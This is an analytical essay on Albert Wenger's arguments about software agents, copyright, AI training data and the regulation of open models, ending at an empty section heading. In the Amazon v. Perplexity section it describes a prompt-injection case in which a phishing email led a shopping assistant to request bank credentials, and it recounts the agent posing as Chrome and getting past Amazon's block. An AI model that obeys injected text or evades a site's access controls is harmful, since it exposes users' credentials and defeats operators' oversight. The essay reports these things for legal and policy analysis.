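# Albert Wenger on AI regulation and informational freedom

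## Informational freedom and the right to use software agents

Albert Wenger is a partner at Union Square Ventures, a New York venture capital firm. He wrote *The World After Capital*, a book about what should follow the industrial economy, and writes the blog Continuations. In both, he argues for what he calls informational freedom, a broad freedom to access, share and build on information and to have software act for you. He also believes that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could destroy humanity or permanently deprive it of its future. These views appear to conflict, since a freedom to copy and run software would extend to powerful AI models.

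Wenger invests in the industry he writes about, and several of his proposals would open markets to the kind of young companies his firm funds. That is a reason to examine his arguments closely, but not to dismiss them. He also holds views that few venture capitalists share, including that patent protection has gone too far.

### Attention and the knowledge loop

Wenger's case starts from the claim that human attention is now the scarce resource, as land was in the agrarian age and capital was in the industrial age. In Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalism in Our Attention Economy* (2022), a podcast interview, he says that the world has plenty of physical capital and that the problem is deciding what to use it for. He thinks markets decide this badly because some of the things that most deserve attention, such as time spent on the foundations of science, will never have a price.

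Where attention has a price, advertisers pay it to companies that gather and resell attention, which is why YouTube's algorithm optimises for engagement. Luigi Zingales, an economist and one of the podcast's hosts, objected that people are masters of their own time, and that if they misjudge its value, the fault is theirs and not the market's. Wenger answered that the failure is systemic because nearly everything people meet on the internet exists to absorb as much of their attention as possible. Much of what he proposes depends on that answer, because if he is right, people need some means of pushing back rather than the better habits that Zingales's view implies.

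Wenger wants people to spend their attention on the knowledge loop, in which they learn something, create something new and share it so that others can learn from it. He counts both art and science as knowledge because they persist and reach people in other times and places. He hopes the Industrial Age will give way to a Knowledge Age, in which markets would still exist but would take up perhaps 20 or 30 per cent of people's attention instead of 80 per cent or more, much as farming shrank without disappearing. He proposes economic, psychological and informational freedom as the way to get there. Economic freedom means a universal basic income (UBI), a regular unconditional payment to everyone. Psychological freedom comes from personal practices that help people notice and direct their own attention.

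In *Informational Freedom*, a chapter of *The World After Capital*, Wenger argues that all limits on digital information are artificial, because a digital copy costs nothing extra to make and distribute. When scribes copied books by hand or factories pressed records, limits on who could have a copy reflected real expense. Now, he writes, somebody has to add cost to the system to make information scarce. He adds that nobody knows in advance which information will turn into knowledge, so it makes sense to keep as much as possible and make it as widely accessible as possible.

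The premise that digital copies are free ignores the time and money needed to make the first one. Wenger replies that these fixed costs have also collapsed, since a musician can now record on a laptop, but his reply is more convincing for songs than for feature films or clinical trials. This weakness matters most for his proposal to cut back copyright.

Wenger concludes that everyone should have an affordable internet connection, which he expects even a low UBI to cover, and that governments should stop walling off national networks as China does with its "Great Firewall". He also supports net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, so that a customer who has paid for bandwidth does not get slower access to Wikipedia because another site paid for priority. He wants regulation to secure this because most places, especially in the United States, lack a competitive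 broadband market.

### A driver's agent

An internet connection is of little use without software, and Wenger thinks users have less control over their software than they once did. The early web ran on an open protocol, in which the term for a browser was "user agent". Users could set the browser to leave out all images, or write a script that saved a copy of every form they submitted. Smartphone apps took that control away, and in the interview Wenger described his phone as a supercomputer that he could not program. People now use a service through the interface its owner built, with their eyes and fingers, while the company uses vast numbers of servers. Wenger once looked for a note about sailing that he had posted on a friend's Facebook wall, and found that he could not search his own posts.

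Wenger's remedy is a right to be represented by a software agent (he earlier used the word "bot"), a program that acts on the user's behalf. His main example is ride-hailing. A driver who works for both Uber and Lyft has to run two apps, sometimes on two phones, and cannot use the phone's computing power to compare their offers. With an agent, the driver would set criteria once, such as a ceiling on commission. The agent would watch every service at once and accept whichever rides left the driver with the most money. A passenger's agent would do the same for fares.

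The larger effect is on new competitors. A ride-hailing network is valuable because drivers and passengers are already on it, so a newcomer struggles to get started even if it charges lower commissions. If drivers' agents already monitor every network, a newcomer's offers reach them from the first day. In *Bots for All of Us*, an earlier version of the chapter published on Continuations, Wenger imagines a network that drivers own cooperatively and that charges only enough to cover its costs. He argues that even the possibility of such a network would weaken the incumbents. He therefore offers agents as an alternative to antitrust law. Users would keep the benefits of a large network, but its owner would lose much of its power over them.

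Wenger argues that investors would still have reason to fund a company like Uber if competition reduced its commission. Uber keeps 25 per cent of each fare. If that fell to 5 per cent, he writes, the company's value might drop from $90 billion to $10 billion, which would still be enough to attract investment. A proportional drop would leave it worth $18 billion, so his figure is cautious in that respect. But his estimate leaves out insurance, customer support and engineering, which are all paid for out of the commission. If they cost more than 5 per cent of fares, the company would not be worth $10 billion. A drivers' cooperative would face the same costs.

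The premise that copies are free gives very little support to the right to use software agents, because an agent that hails rides or searches a catalogue uses another firm's servers, and each request costs that firm money. The right rests on a claim about power, that people should be able to use their own software to deal with a company's software. Accepting or rejecting that claim doesn't commit anyone to a position on copyright or on free access to academic papers.

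### Three laws in the way

Someone who wanted to write a private Facebook client would have to reverse-engineer Facebook's app to learn how it communicates with the company's servers and authenticates the user. Wenger lists three US legal obstacles. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the federal anti-hacking statute. The third obstacle is contract law, because courts treat clicking "I accept" as binding the user to everything in the terms of service. Wenger says that criminal convictions under the two statutes carry mandatory prison sentences. This overstates a serious threat, since both allow a judge to impose a fine instead.

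He would narrow all three so that it is not a violation to use a different program if a person takes only actions that the company's own app already offers.

Besides removing legal obstacles to software agents, Wenger would require companies to serve them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another program or service. He would start small, with ride-hailing companies in New York City. The city already controls the terms on which they operate there and could require them to let drivers connect through a program. Later, every internet service above some threshold number of users would have to offer an API, including the big search engines. When Zingales remarked that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had promoted a similar idea, called middleware, but was vague about how to achieve it, Wenger said that he was not vague at all and proposed a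 price cap. A company could charge no more for its API than it earns from the average free user, so one that earns $40 a year per user from advertising could charge at most $40 a year.

Britain's Open Banking scheme and the European Union's Payment Services Directive are precedents. Both require banks to offer an API so that customers can authorise another company to use their account data without opening a new account. US Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the ACCESS Act to do something similar for social media, though Wenger concedes that it has made little progress.

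Wenger thinks an agent should be able to do anything its user can do on a service and nothing more, so it may not impersonate another user or read other people's private posts. He says companies can enforce these limits with technology, without a law against agents in general. Criminals already run huge networks of hijacked machines despite existing laws, and companies have built defences against them. To guard against agents that secretly work against their owners, he relies on open-source code, which anyone can inspect, and on competition for customers' trust among agent makers, whom he compares to insurance brokers.

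### Simple rights for end users

In January 2024 Wenger condensed this into *Complex Regulation is Bad Regulation*, a post on Continuations. He was responding to Apple's handling of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law he had hoped would end app store lock-in. He complained that Apple had found a way to comply with the letter of the law while defeating its spirit. He proposed that users have the right to access APIs, install software, and get third-party support and repair. Users could delegate these rights to others they trust. In return, a manufacturer or software provider could void the warranty and refuse support once a user exercised one of them.

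Wenger calls himself "pro regulation", meaning that he thinks a society needs rules to get the best out of technological progress. But he thinks a complex world needs simple laws, contrary to the common view, because complex ones favor whoever can afford the most lawyers. Large corporations exploit the complexity and then lobby to preserve it, as he says they do with tax codes. A short list of firm principles would leave them less room to do this.

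Wenger's account of who gains from complexity is plausible, but his remedy is less convincing. A right to API access can be stated in one line, but somebody must still decide which functions the API has to include, what counts as a fair price, and when a security measure amounts to refusing access. Apple's lawyers would be involved in those decisions too. Wenger partly concedes this when he says that the legal system must become able to apply such principles effectively, but he does not say how.

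Wenger does not want these rights to apply everywhere. He thinks companies in a highly competitive market should be free to design their products as they please. Nobody should force a restaurant to sell its ingredients separately, for example, because a customer who prefers to cook can buy them in a shop. To the objection that nobody has to buy an iPhone, Wenger answers that Apple's extraordinary profitability shows it has massive market power. High profits are suggestive evidence at best, since a company can also earn them by making something people like better. A test based on market power also differs from the one in the book, where the duty to offer an API depends on the number of users. The two tests would give opposite answers for a service with a great many users and fierce competitors.

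Wenger describes these rights as "informational freedom" rather than a "right to compute", but the latter phrase fairly describes his proposed right to install software and his wider defence of general-purpose computing, meaning devices that run whatever software their owner chooses. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 protects the private ownership and use of computing resources against government restrictions, whereas Wenger's rights would bind manufacturers and platforms and would need government enforcement.

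### Amazon against Perplexity

A lawsuit over online shopping is now testing the right to use software agents. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can log into a user's Amazon account, compare products and buy one. Amazon wants the assistant out of its store. Its lawyer's letter of 31 October 2025, Kaba (2025), *Demand to Cease and Desist*, gives Amazon's account of the dispute. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a handful of Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's assistant at work in the store, presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon put up a technical block, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

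Perplexity's defence closely resembles Wenger's argument. Customer Experience Dive reported that the company accused Amazon of denying people the right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". In a post that Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quoted, Perplexity said Amazon should welcome easier shopping but is more interested in showing people advertisements and sponsored results. Wenger's complaint about the resale of attention is the same, applied here to a retailer.

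Amazon's letter makes a security argument that deserves serious consideration. It cites reports that Comet was open to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message and the AI system follows them as if they came from its user. In one cited test, the assistant read an obvious phishing email, visited the malicious site and asked its user for bank credentials, with no sign that anything was wrong. According to the letter, Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords, payment details and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for data security. An agent that disguises itself also prevents Amazon from managing any of these risks. Perplexity replies that login credentials stay on the user's device. That addresses the concern about passwords but not about what is on the screen, because the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends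 them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step.

Prompt injection is a harder problem for Wenger's argument than malicious code. He first made the argument about bots that follow a user's script, and open source is a decent safeguard for those because people can read the program and check what it does. He has since extended the argument to AI agents that take instructions in plain language. Text that such an agent reads while working can make it misbehave even if its code is sound, and inspecting the code will not reveal this. Wenger would have users proceed at their own risk, but that does not address costs to others. Amazon says it has had to spend money on tracing Comet's activity and rebuilding its defences.

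Courts have so far disagreed. On 9 March 2026 a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if customers had. Perplexity appealed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Perplexity with Mozilla and EleutherAI, a group that develops open AI models. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws.

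On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the injunction. As the law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the CFAA punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, since everything passes through the user's own machine. The judges therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the assistant as a tool, and they reached the same result under California's parallel statute. They also found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing and its evidence about worse prices and products weak. The court made those findings at a preliminary stage and on a particular record, and they do not show that agents like Comet are safe.

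This is a real but narrow gain for Wenger, since it weakens the second of his three obstacles only for agents built this way. The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents, and the maker of an agent that has more autonomy, or that contacts websites from the maker's own servers, might still be liable. The decision also leaves contract law untouched, and a footnote confirms that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman discusses this footnote in comments appended to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. He worries that if websites put up more contractual barriers, ordinary people may accidentally expose themselves to serious liability. But he also notes that Amazon had made its wishes perfectly clear, and that server operators need some power to keep out attackers, even if they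 will claim more than they need.

Amazon asked the judges to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against the rogue actions of powerful agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so the August ruling stands. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The dispute has therefore moved to the third obstacle on Wenger's list, the one that binds users themselves.

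An assistant that shops through its user's account, at the user's request, passes Wenger's test because it does only what the user could do. The 2024 scheme, in which Perplexity ordered through its own accounts, probably fails. Wenger forbids an agent to pose as another user but doesn't say whether it may pose as an ordinary browser. Amazon compares itself to a restaurant, which may decide whether to work with a delivery app. Wenger would let a restaurant refuse because diners have plenty of other places to eat. Under his 2024 post, the case would depend mostly on a question of fact, whether shoppers have enough alternatives to Amazon.

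A mandatory API would remove agents' reason to hide, because they could identify themselves to Amazon without being shut out. Amazon could then watch for agents that misbehave. Somebody would still have to decide which agents are safe enough to connect. Under the European banking rules that Wenger cites as a model, a financial regulator authorises or registers outside companies before they can use the banks' APIs. Wenger's three rights include no such check and leave the choice of agent to the user.

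## Copyright, patents and the data used to train AI

Wenger wants to cut back sharply on copyright and patents, which restrict what people may do with songs, texts and inventions. Copyright also affects what a company may use to train an AI model, although he developed his argument mostly with music in mind.

### The argument against copyright

In *The World After Capital*, Wenger traces copyright to censorship. Under England's Licensing of the Press Act of 1662, printers needed government approval, which required them to agree to censor criticism of the government and anything contrary to the Church of England's teachings. Those with the right to make copies also held a profitable monopoly. Censorship was an unpopular reason for keeping the monopoly, so by the early 18th century Daniel Defoe and others were arguing instead that authors needed protection from pirates to keep writing. Wenger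 replies that most of the money went to publishers, who usually bought the rights for a single payment.

This history is a weak argument against copyright today, since a rule that began as censorship may still be a good way to pay writers. The long record of art made without copyright is better evidence. People made musical instruments 30,000 years ago, and the oldest known written song is about 3,400 years old. Selling recordings became a business only after the invention of the gramophone in the 1870s, and by Wenger's account the industry's profits peaked in 1999. Before recordings, musicians lived on performances and patronage, and he expects musicians could do so again. He quotes the writer Steven Johnson, who found that income from live music rose as income from recordings fell, so a recording increasingly serves as an advertisement for the concert.

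People made music before copyright, but we can't infer from that how much music they would make without it now, or what kind. Novelists also have no real equivalent of a concert tour as a source of income.

Wenger argues on economic grounds that once a work exists, keeping anyone from it is a pure loss, because another copy costs nothing. The excluded person misses the enjoyment and may also miss the inspiration for a new work. This is right about existing works, but people decide what to make partly based on what they will be able to charge for, so a rule that frees every finished work will leave some works unmade. Wenger accepts this for Hollywood films and elaborate video games, which he says probably nobody would make without some copyright protection. Even there he would limit enforcement, so that a studio could not take down an entire service over one link to a pirated film if the service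 promptly removed the link.

### Paying to reserve rights

Wenger would make attribution the only automatic right, so anyone could copy, share or adapt a work as long as they credited its author. US law has moved in the opposite direction. Wenger notes that Congress made copyright automatic in 1976 by dropping the registration requirement, and in 1998 extended it from 50 to 70 years after the author's death.

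A creator who wanted more than attribution would enter the work in a registry and pay a monthly or annual fee. The registry would check that the work was the applicant's own. Anyone could search it for free, and a streaming service such as Spotify could connect to it to avoid giving away reserved songs. The fee would depend on which rights the creator kept, with a discount for allowing non-commercial use and derivative works. If the creator stopped paying, the work would go back to attribution only.

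Suppose reserving all rights in a song costs $100 a year and the discounted version costs $30 (these figures are illustrative). A songwriter has written 40 songs. She reserves all rights in the three that earn money from films and advertisements and takes the discounted version for two more, so she pays $360 a year. Anyone may perform, sample or sell the other 35 as long as they name her. If one of the three stops earning, she lets its reservation lapse. Present law would give her full rights in all 40 for free, which would cost her $4,000 a year under Wenger's scheme.

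She has to choose before she knows which songs will succeed. If a television series uses one of the 35 after six years, she gets a credit but no money. To be paid, she would have had to spend $600 on the song when nobody wanted it. Unlike a record label, she can't spread that risk over thousands of songs.

Wenger argues that reserving rights to a work imposes costs on everyone else, including the cost of enforcement, so it is fair to charge a fee for it, especially if a universal basic income (UBI) already covers the creator's needs. A UBI would keep a songwriter fed whatever happened to her songs, but it would not put her on equal terms with a record label, and no country yet pays one that covers living costs. If the fee came first, poor creators would have to pay it without that support.

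Wenger varies the fee only by the rights reserved, but a fee that rose with the value the owner claimed for the work would fit his argument better. Reserving a hit shuts out millions of people, compared with almost nobody for an unknown song, so a fee based on the loss to society should be far higher for the hit. Basing the fee on claimed value would also make it less of a burden on the songwriter.

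Wenger's scheme also faces a legal obstacle. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids members from making foreign authors' rights depend on formalities such as registration. The United States could impose the scheme on its own authors, but to cover foreign authors it would have to change the treaty or leave it.

### Patents and prizes

Wenger thinks patents do similar damage one step later in the knowledge loop, because they limit what people can do with knowledge they already have. He points out that nobody patented X-rays, penicillin or Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, and that mathematicians work for years on single problems without the prospect of a patent. He would make patents harder to get and easier to invalidate, and would end them for university research that had received even a little public money. The last change would reverse US policy since the Bayh-Dole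 Act of 1980, which lets universities own patents on federally funded work. Wenger complains that universities have delayed publishing results they hoped to patent.

Wenger would replace some patents with prizes, like the rewards Britain announced in 1714 for a way to find a ship's longitude. Prizes leave the result free for everyone to use, but somebody has to decide who wins. John Harrison, whose marine chronometer solved the longitude problem, quarrelled with the judges for about a decade before Parliament paid him in 1773.

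Mathematics is a poor guide to medicine because proofs don't require clinical trials. Wenger puts the cost of bringing a drug to market at more than $1 billion. He thinks better statistical methods would allow smaller and faster trials, but someone would still have to fund the remaining cost, and the prizes would have to be very large.

### Training on other people's work

Wenger doesn't apply the scheme to AI training in his copyright chapter, and the list of user rights he published on Continuations in 2024 leaves out copyright. His view of training on copyrighted works therefore has to be inferred.

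Most works earn nothing, so few owners would pay to reserve rights under Wenger's scheme. AI developers could copy unreserved works as long as they gave credit, and they could check the registry to see which works they had to license or leave out. If owners could reserve the right to train AI on their works, an author could pay a fee to keep her books out of a model. In that respect, she might be better off than under a legal system that allowed training without permission.

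Crediting authors is harder. A language model learns patterns from a vast number of texts, and its answers do not normally include their names. A developer could publish a list of all the training texts, but being one name among millions would bring an author no readers. A particular answer may draw slightly on a great many works, so there is usually no short list of sources to attach to it.

Wenger might reply that no credit is due. He writes that all authors have read other people's books and all musicians have listened to a great deal of music, and nobody expects them to list every influence. On that view, credit would be due only when a model reproduced a work or adapted it recognisably. But training also involves making copies, and his rule requires anyone who copies a work to credit its author, so his text also supports requiring credit for training.

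The choice matters because creators get credit in return for their work under Wenger's scheme. A musician who gives a song away makes money from it only if listeners learn whose concerts to attend. If a model is trained on the song and the musician isn't credited in its output, the musician loses that publicity as well as the sale.

Wenger comes closest to discussing training data when he writes about medical images. A patient with a digital X-ray can get a second opinion almost at once and, if every doctor is stumped, can post it online in case someone has seen a similar one. He then imagines a huge collection of X-rays labelled with diagnoses, from which machines could learn what to look for. Since running software costs almost nothing, they could eventually diagnose people for free. He writes that how soon this happens and who controls the results will depend on who has access to the images.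 He wants to make all health information public, as part of his wider case against privacy.

This is a direct argument for open training data, but it doesn't apply easily to novels or journalism. The patient gives up an image she was never going to sell and may get a better diagnosis in return, whereas a novelist's work is what she sells, and a system trained on it may compete with her. Wenger doesn't discuss the radiologists who label the X-rays, whose position is much like the novelist's. Pooling the images also wouldn't guarantee free diagnoses, since a company could train on the public collection and charge for the result.

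### What US courts have decided

American courts have analyzed AI training under fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. A use is "transformative" if it adds something new instead of replacing the original.

In June 2025, two federal judges in northern California ruled within days of each other on the use of books to train language models. Bruni's *Training on Trial* explains that both found training on lawfully acquired books to be fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the technology "spectacularly" transformative. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, he also rejected the authors' complaint that training would produce an explosion of competing works, reasoning that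 copyright does not protect against competition from text that copies nobody's book. But he refused to clear Anthropic over books it had taken from pirate websites, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria did not treat the source of the copies as decisive. He ruled for Meta, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He suggested that others might win by showing "market dilution", in which a flood of AI-generated books reduces demand for human-written ones, even if none of the new books copies anyone's text. He expected developers would generally have to pay for training material.

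Wenger's principles are closer to Alsup's ruling on competition than to his ruling on piracy. Under an attribution-only system, a developer could copy any unreserved book without buying it first. Bruni cites the law professor Edward Lee's criticism that Alsup's approach favours rich companies over start-ups and university researchers, because Anthropic spent many millions of dollars buying and scanning books.

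In a much larger dispute, a federal court in New York is hearing the copyright cases against OpenAI together. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 after licensing talks failed. Steiner's *Fair Use Friction in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the newspaper's complaint that the companies' chatbots reproduced articles word for word and cost it subscriptions, licensing fees and advertising.

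On 1 September 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice sided with OpenAI in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), urging the court to treat training and output as separate uses. The department argues that training can't replace an article because it shows the public nothing, and that the court can deal separately with any chatbot output that reproduces one. It also disputes Chhabria's dilution theory, citing Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. Under that theory, the department says, she would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published.

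The department also warns that only the largest technology companies may be able to afford licences, which would leave training to an oligopoly and subsidise old media companies. Wenger makes a similar complaint about complex regulation. But the company that benefits from the department's position is already one of the largest in AI. Techdirt's *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* endorses the legal analysis but distrusts the motives behind it. The court does not have to follow the department's view. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a partisan account of the case, lists developments up to 30 October 2026 but no ruling on fair use.

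### The creators' case

Creators have good reason to resent the gap left by treating training and output separately. Training alone does no harm because it shows nobody anything, and each answer infringes nobody's copyright because it is new text. Together, though, training and output may still take away most of an author's readers, and no court would ever count that loss. Didion did make copies, so she is a better comparison for a model than an ordinary reader is, but she then wrote at the pace of one person, while a model can produce competing text for millions of people at once.

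The problem is more immediate for news publishers. According to Digiday, they argue that when a chatbot answers questions from their articles, people no longer have a reason to visit their sites, so the publishers lose advertising and subscription income. Even a credit with a link would not help much if few people followed it.

Bruni also argues that, even without lost sales, training may extract the expressive value of people's work without putting anything back into the system that encourages them to produce it. If fewer people then write, the models get worse too, because more of their training text has to come from other models.

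Lee, in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (2025), replies that nobody owns a genre, and that it would be unconstitutional to treat new works as harmful merely because they share a genre with the training material. This is a persuasive reading of copyright law, since romance novelists have never been able to sue other people for writing romances. But Wenger can't rely on it, because his argument is about what the law should be. A lawful practice that discouraged people from creating would still slow the knowledge loop and so fail by his standard. The size of this effect is unknown, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* did little to measure it.

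### Open code and closed models

In *Automated Software*, a post on Continuations, Wenger describes writing programs with Claude and says that coding models are so powerful partly because they have read every line of open-source code. They learned to program from it and can also build on it directly. He writes that open source may now atrophy as model-generated code swamps human contributions. He also considers the possibility that models will instead learn by practising against themselves and no longer need existing code.

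The post doesn't connect the possible atrophy of open source to copyright. But open-source code is already close to the system Wenger wants for everything else. His example of attribution is the MIT License, a common open-source licence that lets people do almost anything with a program as long as they keep the author's notice on copies. A model that has learned from the program can write something similar without the notice. If open source does atrophy, attribution alone was not enough to sustain it once machines became its main readers.

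Closed companies can also take from the commons without adding to it. *How Generative AI May Undermine and Enclose the Digital Commons*, a paper whose abstract the P2P Foundation republished, warns that AI models may degrade the shared resources they depend on, and that their makers have no process for returning value to the people who produced the data. Stephen Downes (2026), a writer on open education, answers that open content isn't used up. Anyone can train another model on it, and locking it away now would protect the companies that have already trained on it.

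Downes is right that closing the data would protect incumbents, but open data wouldn't let everyone compete equally, because training also takes computing power and large companies hold private data. Wenger writes that the value of data is "only going up" as code becomes cheap. A company that learns from everyone's public work while keeping its customers' data to itself benefits from both. The right to API access that Wenger proposes would let a customer's agent retrieve her own records, but a competitor would need the records of millions of customers.

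His copyright reform would still help open developers where fair use may not. Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment* identifies data as the main obstacle to defining open-source AI, because developers probably can't supply everything a large model learned from. They have reason to be cautious about sharing data, partly because a right to train on a book doesn't necessarily include a right to republish it in a dataset. Under an attribution-only rule, developers could share every unreserved work they had used, and a university could start from the same collection as a large company.

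Wenger says it is unclear whether open coding models can keep up with closed ones. If they can, he expects continued innovation and pressure on prices. If they can't, much will depend on how hard the closed companies compete with each other. Simon Willison (2026) reports that the technology analyst Ben Thompson has proposed a way to help open models. Thompson wants Congress to declare that collecting training data is fair use and, in return, to stop AI companies from using their terms of service to forbid distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This would fit Wenger's views well, since he already objects to terms of service that restrict what users may do through software.

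## Government control of AI and the release of open models

Wenger wants strong open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because they keep companies with closed models from dominating the market. He usually calls them open source. During 2023 he also became more worried about what people could do with open models.

### Two kinds of risk

In the spring of that year Wenger published a series on Continuations called *Thinking About AI*, which divides the risks of AI into existential and structural ones. Structural risks are those where AI worsens existing problems, such as inequalities of wealth and power. His example is YouTube's recommendations, which favour videos with an emotional hook, repeat opinions the viewer already holds and give the most influence to people who are already popular.

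Wenger's remedy for structural risk was more AI with broader access. After watching a video against universal basic income, he asked ChatGPT for videos in favour and quickly got a list. He was sure it could also give decent free legal advice, but rules about who may practise law would probably leave that benefit to law firms. He thought regulation should focus on preventing a few huge models from dominating. He saw little use in making companies publish their algorithms, which mean little without the data running through them. He also pointed out that publishing a neural network's weights amounts to giving the model away.

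The next post in the series covered existential risk. A superintelligence might find humans in the way of its goals, and it could spread across many computers before anyone noticed. Wenger thinks there is a good chance it would be benevolent, but says that any probability of disaster above zero is reason for caution. That test is too weak, because almost every disaster has some probability above zero, and a government can't use it to decide how much freedom is worth giving up.

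Wenger gives a better reason in *Artificial Intelligence Existential Risk Dilemmas*, where he calls existential risk the "high order bit", the digit of a binary number that outweighs all the digits after it, because people can only deal with inequality if they are still alive. This puts existential risk ahead of inequality, but it doesn't settle what to do when a remedy for one makes the other worse, as giving many people access to many powerful models might. Wenger had promised to explain why wide access might not increase existential risk. His next post instead proposed building a benign superintelligence, trained on a large body of moral reasoning before it sees the rest of the web, and hardening civilisation against disasters of every kind, partly by making chips in many more and smaller factories. Neither proposal shows that a dangerous model becomes safer when more people have it.

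Wenger also worried that companies such as OpenAI might be using existential risk to get governments to slow their competitors. He recalled that Facebook didn't object to much privacy regulation because smaller companies would find it harder to comply. Anthropic now faces the same suspicion, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in July 2026 for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that a rich laboratory can comply with such rules more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, but small developers would lose that protection once their models were capable enough to compete with those of the leading companies.

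### Between Scylla and Charybdis

In November 2023 Wenger brought these worries together in *AI Safety Between Scylla and Charybdis and an Unpopular Way Forward*, named after the two sea monsters that Odysseus had to sail between. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The risks are real, and anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.
2. Mild regulation that lets companies carry on would concentrate power in a few of them and leave their profit motive in place.
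3. Such regulation would also be pointless unless governments stopped others from publishing equally capable models, and that would take ever more control over code, chips and algorithms.
4. No government should have that much power.

Wenger aims his opening claim at technology optimists who dismiss the risks, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He admits that people like himself, who have "strongly favored permissionless innovation", meaning the freedom to build and release things without asking first, need to face the problem. This is a substantial concession, since he had called for broader access to AI only months earlier. He thinks the only consistent way to continue at full speed is to accept that AI may replace humanity. He attributes that acceptance to the "e/acc" movement and rejects it because he loves humanity.

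But people can also consistently support open models without welcoming human extinction. They can believe, rightly or wrongly, that open models carry real risks but help defenders more than attackers. More than 200 companies and organisations took roughly that view in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft hosts on its website.

Wenger's argument about profit is also incomplete. Airlines and drug companies have commercial reasons to cut corners too, which is why governments regulate them. His argument about concentration is stronger, since he expects AI to power almost everything, and safety rules alone would not stop a few companies from controlling it.

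Wenger's argument depends mostly on the claim that government control must keep growing. He asks why anyone would regulate closed models if people could download an equivalent. One answer is that open models usually arrive later. A delay of several months could give software companies time to fix weaknesses that a new model had found, even if everybody eventually got a similar model. Regulation that only delays access may still be worth having, and it doesn't require a government to suppress every open model.

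### Export controls on chips

Wenger gave faster chips as an example of what governments would end up controlling, but the United States had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a year before he wrote. A fair test of his claim is whether the controls have kept growing.

In November 2023 the US Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for chip exports to companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Crowell & Moring (2026) report that the department confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still covers these companies' subsidiaries abroad. A January 2025 rule would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), it would also have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration declined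 to enforce the rule. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) then set conditions for selling certain chips to China. Shipments of a product there could not exceed half of what its maker shipped for use in the United States, and buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users.

The department expanded its controls again on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips that an exporter knows will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The clusters that train leading models use far more. Linked data centres count together, and an operator that takes on Chinese customers after buying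 its chips can also fall under the rule. The department also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips would be diverted.

The rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions, according to the bureau that issued it (BIS, 2026). Wenger expected control to spread this way, with governments extending their restrictions as people found ways around them.

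The same rule is also evidence against Wenger's prediction, because it abolished the export classification for model weights that the January 2025 rule had created. The government gave up a formal control on models while tightening its control on chips to keep computing power from a rival state. Wenger had expected governments to extend their control for a different reason, to make the regulation of AI companies work.

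Mishcon de Reya argues that computing power is the only thing governments can realistically control, because chips are scarce and traceable while software can be copied at almost no cost. If so, a government could limit the largest training runs without supervising what programmers write. But as training methods improve, a given ability requires fewer chips. Amodei says that distillation, or training on another model's answers, already lets Chinese companies partly evade the chip controls, and he wants governments to stop industrial-scale distillation. Governments would then be restricting a training method because restricting chips had not been enough, which is very close to what Wenger predicted.

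Wenger's own proposal for more and smaller chip factories would make dangerous training harder for governments to limit. Chips are easy to control partly because few places can make the best ones. If many places could, a government would have to watch far more people.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

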